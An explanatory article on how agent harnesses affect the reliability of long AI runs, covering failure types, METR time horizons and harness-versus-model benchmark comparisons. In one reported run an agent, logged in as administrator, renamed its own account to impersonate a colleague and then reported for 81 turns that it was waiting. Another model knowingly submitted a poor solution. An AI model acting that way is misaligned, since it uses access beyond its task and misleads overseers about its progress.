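# Agent harnesses and the reliability of long runs: evidence on decision failures and execution failures

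## What a harness is, and how a long run can fail

An AI agent is a large language model that works through a task in many steps, such as opening a file, running a command, reading the output and deciding what to do next. The model only takes in text and produces text, and it retains nothing between calls. Other software has to supply the text, carry out the actions the model requests, store what has happened so far and end the run. Engineers call this software the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. Claude Code and Codex CLI are harnesses for programming, and the model inside Claude Code is Claude.

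The term "harness" was first used in software testing, where a test harness is the set of scripts that runs a piece of code under controlled conditions. Machine-learning researchers then applied the term to the suites that score a model on a benchmark. De Macedo (2026) traces this history in *What makes a harness a harness* and finds that an agent harness differs from an evaluation harness because it acts during the work rather than measuring it afterwards.

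Agents now take on jobs that would occupy a skilled person for hours or days, and these long jobs can go wrong at many points. Developers have responded by adding parts to the harness, such as note files that outlast the model's working context, tests that the work must pass, and points where a person must give approval. Whether these parts make agents fail less often has to be measured, and it depends on which failures are common, because a check that catches a mistyped command doesn't help when the agent has set out to do the wrong thing.

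### One turn of the loop

For example, an online shop might use an agent to answer customers. A customer writes that the mug in her order arrived broken and asks for a refund.

The harness starts the turn by building the context, which is everything the model will read on this call: standing instructions, the shop's refund policy, a description of each tool, the customer's message and some record of earlier steps. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so on a long job a component of the harness called the context manager has to drop or shorten old material. Many harnesses also have a memory, such as a set of files outside the window, from which they can retrieve notes later.

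The model answers with text, which may be a message to the customer or a tool call, a structured request such as "look up order 4417". A tool call is only a proposal until the harness runs it. The harness reads the request and may hold it at an approval gate, where a rule, another model or a person must permit the action. Looking up an order would normally need no permission, but paying out money might. If the action is allowed, the harness runs the call and adds the result, whether an order record or an error message, to the context for the next turn.

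Finally, the harness either stops the run or continues it. A simple harness stops when the model requests no more tools or the run reaches its limit on steps, time or money. A stricter one first passes the work to a verifier, which is a test, rule or model that checks whether it is correct and complete. Verifiers make mistakes, and a false pass occurs when one accepts a wrong result as complete. Some harnesses also retry calls that failed for a temporary reason, such as a network fault, and some save checkpoints, which are states from which a run can resume.

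De Macedo's definition requires only the loop, a tool interface, active management of the context, and at least one control that works whether or not the model follows its instructions. It treats memory, verifiers and other components as better ways of doing one of those jobs. This is stricter than ordinary usage. A script that appends every output to an ever-growing history would not qualify, though many people would call it a harness.

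For measurement, the boundary between harness and model matters more than the exact list of the harness's parts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as a model plus a harness. The same model in two different harnesses is therefore two agents, and a benchmark score measures the model and harness together.

### Runs, and what counts as a long one

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from first step to last, and its trajectory is the recorded sequence of actions and observations. "Long" is harder to define. One can count tool calls, clock time, changes to outside systems, or tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), and a run can be long by one measure but short by another. Wang and colleagues point to Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, where runs exceed 20 million tokens although the decisions are simple.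 Repeated failures can also raise the step count, turning a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

Wang and colleagues describe a run that shows why the number of actions is a poor way to identify a long-horizon task. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes, but only two of those actions changed anything outside the agent, and those two caused the failure. Wang and colleagues therefore define a long-horizon task as one whose outcome depends on keeping state, respecting dependencies or recovering from errors over many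 steps.

Success needs two measures, pass@1 and pass^k. Pass@1 is the probability that a single run succeeds. Pass^k is the probability that all k runs of the same task succeed, so it measures consistency. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) matches pass@1 to capability and pass^k to reliability. It cites a 2024 result in which GPT-4o scored 61% on retail customer-service tasks for a single run, but only 25% when all eight runs of a task had to succeed.

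If runs were independent and every task had the same success probability p, pass^k would be p^k. For GPT-4o that would be 0.61^8, or about 2%. The measured 25% is far higher, probably because the agent solves some tasks nearly always and others nearly never. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports this pattern for an agent running GPT-5. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed third were coin flips, pass@1 would be 50% and pass^4 would be 35%. If every task were a coin flip, pass@1 would still be 50%, but pass^4 would be 6%.

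### How a refund goes wrong

Suppose the customer ordered an £18 mug and a £60 teapot, the parcel arrived twelve days ago, and the shop refunds any item a customer reports broken within thirty days. The right outcome is an £18 refund for the mug.

In a decision failure, the agent chooses a wrong goal, plan, belief or action even though it has adequate information. For example, the agent has the policy and the order record in its context, and every tool call works as it intended. But it wrongly concludes that one broken item entitles the customer to the price of the whole order, and it pays her £78.

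In an execution failure, the agent makes a sound choice but carries it out wrongly or not at all. For example, it concludes that a customer is owed £18 but enters 18 in a field that takes pence, so she gets 18p. Or it tells her the money is on its way but never makes the tool call to send the payment.

In a harness failure, the software around the agent ends or corrupts the run. For example, the agent issues the right call and the payment service pays the customer, but the confirmation arrives late. The harness treats the delay as a failed call and sends it again, so the customer is paid twice and receives £36 in total. Wang and colleagues found a simpler harness failure in a public collection of failed runs. A model provider's content filter cut off the agent in charge, and the harness then output a final answer that no agent had produced.

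The condition about adequate information affects how this error is classified. If the context manager had dropped the refund policy before the agent made its choice, the same £78 payment would be a harness failure, because the agent could have got it right only by luck. The customer receives £78 either way, so only the trajectory can distinguish the two cases. Sometimes even the trajectory is not enough, because an agent that pays £78 without explanation may have misread the policy or copied the order total into the wrong field. Researchers also classify failures differently. Wang and colleagues, for instance, separate invented facts and misread observations from wrong decisions.

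Not every mistake ends in failure. An agent that sees "refunded £0.18" come back and then pays the missing £17.82 has recovered from its error. To explain a failed run, we look for its origin step, the earliest step at which the run left a correct course in a way that led to its failure. In the Alex Turner run, this was the agent's choice to rename an account instead of searching the staff directory. The mistake only became visible later, in the 81 turns of waiting.

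### The arithmetic of length

An agent can fail a long task even when no single step is hard. Suppose that each step fails with probability e, independently of the others, and that one failed step causes the whole run to fail. Then a run of n steps succeeds with probability (1 − e)^n. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete a 10-step run 90% of the time and a 100-step run only 37% of the time.

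Now let q be the probability that the agent starts with a wrong plan, so that the run fails however carefully the agent carries it out. The probability of success becomes (1 − q)(1 − e)^n. With q at 20% and e at 1%, the probabilities of success are as follows.

| | 10 steps | 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both kinds of error | 72% | 29% |
| No plan errors | 90% | 37% |
| No step errors | 80% | 80% |

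Fixing the plan helps more than fixing the steps in a 10-step run, but fixing the steps helps far more in a 100-step run. The two fixes help equally at about 22 steps, where 0.99^n has fallen to 80%.

This illustration uses invented values for q and e, and real agents violate its assumptions. Their errors are correlated. Khanal and colleagues note that an agent confused at one step tends to stay confused at the next. Agents also revise their plans and make new choices during a long task, so q may grow with length. If it does, the right-hand column understates the benefit of better decisions.

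The formula also leaves out repair. If a verifier caught nine in ten step errors and the agent then fixed them, the effective error rate would drop from 1% to 0.1%, and success over 100 steps would rise from 29% to 72%. A verifier that only checked each step against the plan would not catch a wrong plan.

### Half-lives and time horizons

Agents' measured success falls as tasks get longer, and METR has built its best-known statistic on that fact. METR defines a task's length as the time a human expert needs to complete it. Its staff run an agent several times on each of more than a hundred software tasks, fit a curve of success against human time, and find the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%. These are the agent's 50% and 80% time horizons. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent works. On tasks it completes, the agent is typically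 several times faster than a person.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest process that could produce such curves, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute the task would take a human. This is the step formula with minutes in place of steps. Success then decays exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon, h, is the agent's half-life. The agent succeeds on a task of length t with probability 0.5^(t/h), so doubling the length squares the success rate. Under this model, the 80% horizon must be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth of it. Ord took the rough fit to METR's data as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many sequential subtasks, any of which can cause the whole task to fail, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier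 mistakes.

Measured 80% horizons were shorter than this. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put them at a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord thought the ratio of the two was close enough to 0.322, given the noise.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons looks larger for a much stronger model. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, or two working days. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* gives a second-hand figure of "over three hours" for the 80% horizon. A constant failure rate with a half-life of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of more than five hours. The 50% horizon is therefore a poor guide to the length of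 task the agent can complete four times in five.

The ratio itself deserves little weight. METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The estimates were already imprecise before Mythos. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so the suite could do little to set an upper limit on its horizon.

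In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus makes the more basic complaint that a 50% success bar does not address reliability at all. He is right that much useful work needs a higher success rate, though METR also publishes the 80% figures. A 99% horizon can't be measured reliably for now. It would take many more tasks, and very short ones, and METR expects that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

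METR has since moved on to a harder suite with longer and more open-ended tasks, described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which it published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Results were worse where the work called for judgment. When models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

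Figures from everyday work are lower too. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's estimates that, in October 2026, its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research assignments and 35% of four-to-eight-hour ones without human help. Under a constant failure rate, doubling the length would have cut 46% to about 21%. The categories are broad and the estimates come from the company, but the decline is much smaller than a constant failure rate predicts.

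In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord drops his assumption of a constant failure rate and accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, to METR's data. The curve's shape parameter k is 1 if the failure rate stays constant over a task, below 1 if it falls and above 1 if it rises. Every model had a k below 1, most of them near 0.6, and humans had a k of about 0.37. A k of 0.6 would put the 80% horizon at roughly 0.15 of the 50% horizon, which is closer to what METR measures than a constant rate would give. The Weibull fit is a weak guide to very high reliability, because METR's own curve fits about as well and the two differ by a factor of twenty on the 99% horizon.

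The average failure rate can fall over time even if agents don't become more reliable as they work. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant 10% chance of failure per hour and the other half a constant 50%. Average success is 70% at one hour and 36% at four hours, whereas a constant 30% failure rate across all tasks would give 24% at four hours. The average failure rate falls because most of the hard tasks fail early, leaving mostly easy ones still running. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that success curves like METR's, when shallow enough for the failure rate to seem to fall, are equally compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task.

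Repeated runs can provide the missing information, under some assumptions. If the failure rate is constant within a task, requiring two runs to succeed has the same effect on the success curve as doubling the task length, and requiring four shortens the horizon by a factor of four. If the rate falls, the horizon shortens by at least that much. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's runs in which the four-run horizon was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, and another in which all runs of a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. Zhao's own estimates reject a falling rate for five frontier models in METR's first data release, but in the later release the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Where the estimates do reject a falling rate, the failure rate may rise as a run goes on, or human time may be a loose measure of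 how hard a task is for a machine.

A harness designer would want to know whether agents get worse as a run lengthens or whether some tasks are just beyond the model. Trimming the context or starting afresh from notes might help with the first problem, but neither would help with the second. Zhao concludes that it would take experiments on the same task at several lengths to tell them apart. METR's curves also cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the harness, because each run scores a model together with the scaffold that METR's staff chose for it. Marcus suspects that much of the recent progress came from code interpreters, verification and harnesses, and that larger models contributed less than the graph suggests.

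## How much results change when only the harness changes

Running one model in several harnesses on the same tasks shows how much the harness alone can change the score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects such comparisons and argues that when models of similar strength work on long tasks, the choice of harness often matters more than the choice of model. If so, the rankings on a leaderboard that doesn't name the harnesses may mostly reflect differences between harnesses.

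One example comes from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which an agent must change a software project's code so that a set of tests passes. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in SEAL, a standard harness for the benchmark, and 55.4% in Claude Code, a gain of 9.5 points. The scores of the six leading models, all running in SEAL, differed by at most 4.9 points. These figures come from a leaderboard published by Morph, which sells tools for coding agents. One of those tools, a search assistant, added about two points to each score, which was enough to reverse the order of two models.

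The Holistic Agent Leaderboard shows larger gaps between harnesses. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) built its common infrastructure for testing agents and used it for 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. They offer two harnesses for one small set of coding tasks: SWE-Agent, which has an interface for editing code repositories, and HAL Generalist, which handles tasks of any kind. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-Agent and 34% with HAL Generalist, GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, and o4-mini's two scores differed by nearly 48 points.

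Harness changes have also raised scores on Terminal-Bench 2, where agents work through a command line. GPT-5.4 went from 69.7% to 77.0% after an automated method, Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), rewrote its harness using evidence from earlier runs. LangChain raised another model's score from 52.8% to 66.5% with a new prompt, extra software around the tool calls and more verification. The same harness scored lower with a different model.

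### Splitting the variance

A list of gaps doesn't show how much the harness matters relative to the model. For that, Zhang and colleagues propose running every model in every harness and splitting the variance of the scores into three parts. If B(M, H) is the score of model M in harness H, then

Var(B) = Var over models of each model's mean score + Var over harnesses of each harness's mean score + interaction.

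The interaction is whatever the two averages leave unexplained. It is large when a harness helps some models much more than others.

In the scores above, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averages 51% across the two harnesses and GPT-5 averages 29%, which gives a variance of 121 squared points between models. The harnesses average 57% and 23% across the two models, which gives a variance of 289. These add up to the total variance of 410, so the harness accounts for 70% of it, the model for 30% and the interaction for none. The harness affected scores more than the model did here, but it didn't change the ranking, because Claude led by 22 points in both harnesses. Rankings become unreliable only when the interaction is large compared with the gaps between models.

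Zhang and colleagues summarise a grid of scores with the ratio HV/MV. HV is the variance of one model's scores across harnesses, averaged over the models. MV is the variance across models within one harness, averaged over the harnesses. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) prove in *MedicalHarness* that both averages contain the full interaction term. The ratio therefore exceeds 1 exactly when the harness part of the variance exceeds the model part.

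### A three-by-three experiment

Public harnesses come from different teams with different engineering budgets, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They took 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older set of bugs in public software projects, and ran three models twice in each of three harnesses, with a limit of 50 steps per run.

The minimal harness kept every earlier step in the context and had no retries or checks. The improved harness summarised old steps, retrieved the relevant ones, showed the model fewer tools and retried calls that failed for temporary reasons. The full harness added a self-check at each step, a detector for repeated actions, validation of the final code change and a way to return to earlier checkpoints. The table gives pass@1 in percent.

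| | Minimal | Improved | Full | Range across harnesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 8.5 |
| Range across models | 3.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | |

Harness variance (HV) was 18.5 squared points and model variance (MV) was 2.4, a ratio of 7.8. The harness accounted for 88% of the total variance in the nine scores, the interaction between harness and model for 9%, and the model for 3%.

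The experiment is good evidence that a harness can add 8 to 13 points to a fixed model's score. The ratio is much weaker evidence that harnesses matter more than models, because it depends on which models and harnesses were tested. The researchers picked three models with similar scores on a public coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6), so the variance between models was likely to be small. Replacing Kimi K2.6 with a model that scored 20 points lower in every harness would leave HV unchanged but reduce the ratio from 7.8 to about 0.2. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to comparable models, but concede that they have no clean test of comparability, since the leaderboard scores they used also depend on harnesses.

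The choice of harnesses matters in the same way. Comparing a deliberately bare harness with a full one guarantees a wide range, whereas someone choosing between two mature products may face a narrow one. The SWE-bench Pro comparison has a similar weakness, because it sets one model's gain in a harness built by that model's developer against the spread among six models that were listed because they were near the top. The public results also suffer from selection after the fact. Every harness change in the table that Zhang and colleagues compiled was an improvement, as we'd expect if developers publish the changes that worked, so we can't use the table to estimate how much a typical change achieves.

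In six of nine possible comparisons in the grid, one model beats another in one harness and loses to it in a second. Three of these six reversals depend on a half-point lead, and in the first of the two runs the models were tied at those points. With 100 tasks, the standard error of each score is about five points, so a different sample could easily reorder the models. The harness effect is harder to dismiss as chance, because all three models improved with both changes of harness.

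The full harness used fewer tokens than the minimal one with every model, and about half as many with GPT-5.4, so higher token use doesn't explain that effect. But runs in the minimal harness often reached a plausible fix and then ran out of steps, so a looser step limit might have narrowed the gap. The tasks were also short for a claim about long-horizon work, since 91 of the 100 would take a person less than an hour.

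Leaked test data can also inflate a harness's score. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard the results of one harness for airline customer service because its worked examples contained benchmark data. They also warn that harnesses sometimes fail silently when paired with a new model, which makes the model look weaker than it is. Such failures could have caused some of the 34-point drop in HAL Generalist, and the scores alone aren't enough to rule this out.

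### Where the harness made little difference

METR measures most of its time horizons with two of its own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. Sceptics asked whether commercial products would do much better, and METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests this directly. ReAct is a plain loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe adds deliberation before every action. One model call gives advice, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals so that only the best one runs.

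Neither Claude Code nor Codex was clearly better than the METR scaffold it was tested against. METR resampled its results many times and counted how often each harness came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR also quadrupled Claude Code's token budget to 32 million in case it needed more, but the result barely changed.

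The runs suggest why products with far more engineering behind them didn't do better. Claude Code and Codex are usually used with a person checking in, but METR's tasks have no such person. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, even though there was no user. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, discovered at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. This was a decision failure. METR's researcher suspected that the model was reluctant to reopen items it had ticked off a list, and Claude Code's prompts encourage such lists on long tasks.

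The same model scored 9.5 points higher on SWE-bench Pro with Claude Code than with SEAL. That test and METR's comparison of Claude Code with ReAct used different tasks and measures, and METR's was too imprecise to rule out a moderate gain. But the size of a harness effect also depends on which harness is used for comparison, so both results would make sense if Claude Code were much better than SEAL and about as good as ReAct.

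Wang, Zhao and Ding tested a larger grid of models and harnesses than Zhang and colleagues did, and found that results depended mostly on the model. They ran five open-weight models in five harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, on 107 medical tasks, three times each. The tasks involved calculating clinical scores, finding facts in long patient histories, processing clinical data and working through hospital web portals. Every run had the same one-hour limit, and each model ran on the same servers with the same settings. On average across the four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, their interaction for 12% and chance differences between repeated runs for 18%.

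The HV/MV ratio was below 1 on all four kinds of task, from 0.18 for clinical calculation to 0.64 for patient histories. When the researchers dropped two of the five models, the ratio for patient histories rose to 1.45, reversing the result for that task. Zhang and colleagues had said that an experiment with MV above HV would refute their thesis if the models were comparable and the tasks long. These models ranged from 26 to 120 billion parameters and were not matched for ability, so the experiment does not refute the thesis, but the thesis applies only under those narrow conditions.

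No harness was best for every combination of model and task type. The leading harness was clearly ahead of the runner-up in only two of the 20 combinations, and both times it was Claude Code running GPT-OSS-120B.

Wang, Zhao and Ding also looked at how runs ended. For clinical calculation and patient histories, they compared how often each harness produced an answer with how good the answers were on tasks that every harness had answered. In eight of ten cases, answer quality differed by only 2 to 6 points between the best and worst harness, while the share of runs that produced an answer differed by up to 54 points. With the model Qwen3.6, one harness reached the time limit in 50 of 96 calculation runs. Much of the harness effect therefore came from whether the agent finished rather than from how good its answers were.

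The interaction can come from something as simple as how the model has to call tools. Some harnesses save context by hiding most tools behind a search function, so the model must find a tool and then call it through a special command. In the researchers' test harness, Qwen3.6 found the tools but kept calling them directly by name, and the harness rejected those calls. This happened in 95 of 96 calculation runs, and the agent used three times as many tokens for the same score. In a commercial-style harness with a similar feature, turning the search off raised Qwen3.6's score from 17% to 50% on 12 web tasks. The model often chose a suitable tool, but the interface made it hard to use.

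Other variance decompositions give the harness an even smaller share, partly because they compare fewer harnesses or include more sources of variance. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) identifies the model as the main influence across eight scientific environments, but it compared only two simple loops, which performed about equally on average. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), task difficulty accounts for about 33% of the variance and differences between benchmarks for about 26%, while the interaction between model and scaffold accounts for less than 1%. The two grids above average over tasks before splitting the variance, so their totals exclude task difficulty, and a 1% share in one analysis and a 12% share in another can describe similar agents.

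A harness that helps on one benchmark may not help on another. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which analyses about 60,000 safety outcomes rather than task success, attributes 1.5% of the variance to the interaction between scaffold and benchmark, roughly three times the effect of the scaffold alone. The ReAct design performed about as well as Claude Code in METR's tests, but it came last of four scaffolds for all three models in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026). GPT-4o solved 10 of 15 retail customer-service tasks with ordinary tool calls and 6 with ReAct. These numbers are rough because each task was run only once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 also each solved three fewer tasks with ReAct.

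### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, a single model's score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with a change of harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must work out by playing. Scores depend on how few actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for OpenAI's model at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

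| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness is a minimal interface that works the same way for every company's models. In it, the model chooses which notes to carry from one turn to the next. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between turns and condenses the conversation when it grows too long, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models. At the same reasoning effort, the two harnesses' scores differ by 36 to 81 points. Reasoning effort greatly affected scores in the Standard harness but barely affected them in the Adapter, which also cost less at every effort level.

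OpenAI had already found the likely cause with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. The model had to work out the game again on every turn from a list of moves and some short notes. When the harness preserved the reasoning and condensed old material, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize, which organises the benchmark, found the same pattern in its tests of Astra.

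These results show that a harness can hide most of a model's ability. They don't show that a good harness can replace a good model, since GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% even with its reasoning preserved. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, changed both the model and the harness. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, so about 55 points of the difference came from the better model and about 37 from the Adapter.

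The games also have fixed rules and a narrow format, so the gap may not carry over to office work or programming. Both headline numbers are the best of six settings, and neither measures how often Astra would repeat its performance on the same game. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. It uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies and the Adapter to see what a model can do with its maker's own tools.

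### A higher average or a more consistent agent

An agent's average success rate can rise because it begins to solve tasks that it always failed, or because it succeeds every time on tasks that it used to solve only sometimes. In *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) aimed for the second kind of improvement by building RiseHarness, a system that rewrites a harness without changing the model.

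RiseHarness starts with "flipping tasks", on which the same model in the same harness has both succeeded and failed. It compares what the agent did in a successful run and a failed one. It also checks a log of the harness's internal operations, because a command the model requested may never have reached the terminal. It then proposes changes to the harness to address problems that recur across tasks, often drawing on designs from other harnesses. It tests each change on the full set of tasks and keeps it if the average pass rate beats a baseline.

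The researchers improved a harness called Terminus-2 separately for two models, GPT-6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on the 100 tasks of Terminal-Bench Hard. With four runs per task, DeepSeek's pass@1 rose from 56.8% to 64.0%. The share of tasks it solved in all four runs (pass^4) rose from 37% to 51%, while the share it solved at least once rose only from 71% to 73%, so most of the gain was in consistency. Flipping tasks, which it solved in some runs but not others, fell from 34 to 22. GPT-6-sol showed a smaller version of the same pattern, with pass^4 rising from 39% to 46% and flipping tasks falling from 20 to 14.

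The system chose its changes by their scores on these same tasks, so some of the improvement may be luck. DeepSeek's results are a reason to suspect this. After the first three of four successive changes to its harness, pass@1 was within a point of where it started. The fourth change added 6.5 points, but it lowered the score by 4.2 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks not used in the design.

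The next table shows whether the gains hold on that second benchmark and what happens when the two models swap final harnesses. Each cell gives pass@1 followed by pass^4, in percent.

| Model and benchmark | Terminus-2 | Harness made for this model | Harness made for the other model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek, Terminal-Bench Hard | 56.8 / 37.0 | 64.0 / 51.0 | 58.3 / 45.0 |
| DeepSeek, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 72.2 / 58.4 | 75.3 / 65.2 | 73.0 / 62.9 |
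| GPT-6-sol, Terminal-Bench Hard | 50.3 / 39.0 | 55.5 / 46.0 | 52.8 / 42.0 |
| GPT-6-sol, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 78.7 / 68.5 | 81.7 / 69.7 | 75.8 / 60.7 |

About half of DeepSeek's gain in consistency carried over to the new tasks. The number of tasks it solved every time rose by six, out of 89, and the number it solved only some of the time fell from 25 to 18. Almost none of GPT-6-sol's gain in consistency carried over. Its average rose by three points, but the number of tasks it solved every time rose by only one, as did the number it solved only some of the time.

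Transfer between models was weaker still. Each model did best in its own harness. DeepSeek did a little better in GPT-6-sol's harness than in Terminus-2, and its pass^4 improved on both benchmarks. GPT-6-sol gained from DeepSeek's harness on the original tasks but lost on the new ones, where its pass^4 fell by eight points. Most of the changes in DeepSeek's harness required the agent to supply more evidence before declaring a task complete, while those in GPT-6-sol's harness restored lost terminal sessions and showed the model what it had changed, so changes that help one model may only hinder another with different habits.

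Harnesses with similar average pass rates can differ in consistency. In the same study, GPT-6-sol passed 280 of 356 runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with both ModularRSI and Terminus-2. But ModularRSI had 22 flipping tasks, compared with 16 for Terminus-2, and two fewer tasks that passed in every run. With the AHE harness, the model passed 278 runs, but its pass^4 was 61%, compared with 69% for Terminus-2. AHE is the method behind the seven-point gain for GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2, so a harness-design method that raised one model's average left a later model's average almost unchanged and made its results less consistent.

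The clearest improvement came from fixing a harness failure in an earlier experiment with another model, GPT-5.6-Terra. When a command's data contained a tab character, the terminal software could treat the tab as a key press, so the command that ran differed from the one the model had written. The model's decisions did not need correcting. Wang, Shi and colleagues changed the harness to pass the tab through unaltered, and Pass^4 rose from 22% to 29% on Terminal-Bench Hard and from 35% to 44% on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

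## Experiments that test execution and planning separately

A change of harness can raise an agent's score without showing whether the agent had been planning badly or executing good plans badly. To separate the two, researchers can supply a correct plan, so that most of the remaining failures must come from execution, or make execution trivial, so that most must come from planning.

In the earlier formula for a run's success, (1 − q)(1 − e)^n, a correct plan sets q to zero and flawless execution sets e to zero. With the values used there, an agent given a correct plan would still fail 63% of its 100-step runs, which shows that execution is hard. Testing whether planning is also hard requires comparing this result with the agent's performance on its own plans. The correct plan would raise its success rate by only about seven percentage points.

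The result also depends on how detailed the supplied plan is. In the refund example, the plan might be "refund the broken item", which leaves the agent to work out which item broke, find its price and choose a tool. A mistake in any of these would count as an execution failure. The plan "refund £18 for the mug on order 4417" removes most of those chances for error. If the plan contains the exact tool call, with 1800 in the field for pence, the agent only has to copy it. The same agent could show many execution failures with the first plan and almost none with the third, so we can't interpret a failure rate without knowing which decisions the plan left to the agent.

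### Keeping a running total

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that requires no planning. They were responding to *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which Shojaee and colleagues interpreted the failure of reasoning models on longer puzzles as evidence of a limit on the models' reasoning. Sinha and colleagues pointed out that the models followed the right procedure for many steps before they failed, and suspected that the failures came from mistakes in executing it.

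In the paper's task, the model receives a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn names one or more words. The model must look up their values, add them to a running total and reply with the new total. The named words serve as the plan, and the dictionary supplies the knowledge. In the paper's sample, "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, so the correct reply to a turn with both words is 57. The next turn names "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), so the correct reply is −39.

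The researchers measured accuracy in two ways. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistakes up to a given turn. Turn accuracy measures only whether the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

The experiment used seven open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. On each turn, the models received one word and had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even with the best model, Qwen3-32B, more than half of the runs contained a mistake by turn 15. With a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would take 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake. For that to happen in 15 turns, the average error rate must be about 4.5% per turn.

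Larger models lasted for more turns, although most of the smaller ones could already do a single step almost perfectly. Sinha and colleagues argue from this that short tests understate progress. If step accuracy p is constant and the model never corrects itself, the length at which half the runs fail is ln 0.5 / ln p. Raising p from 99% to 99.5% looks negligible on a short test, but it doubles that length from about 69 steps to about 138.

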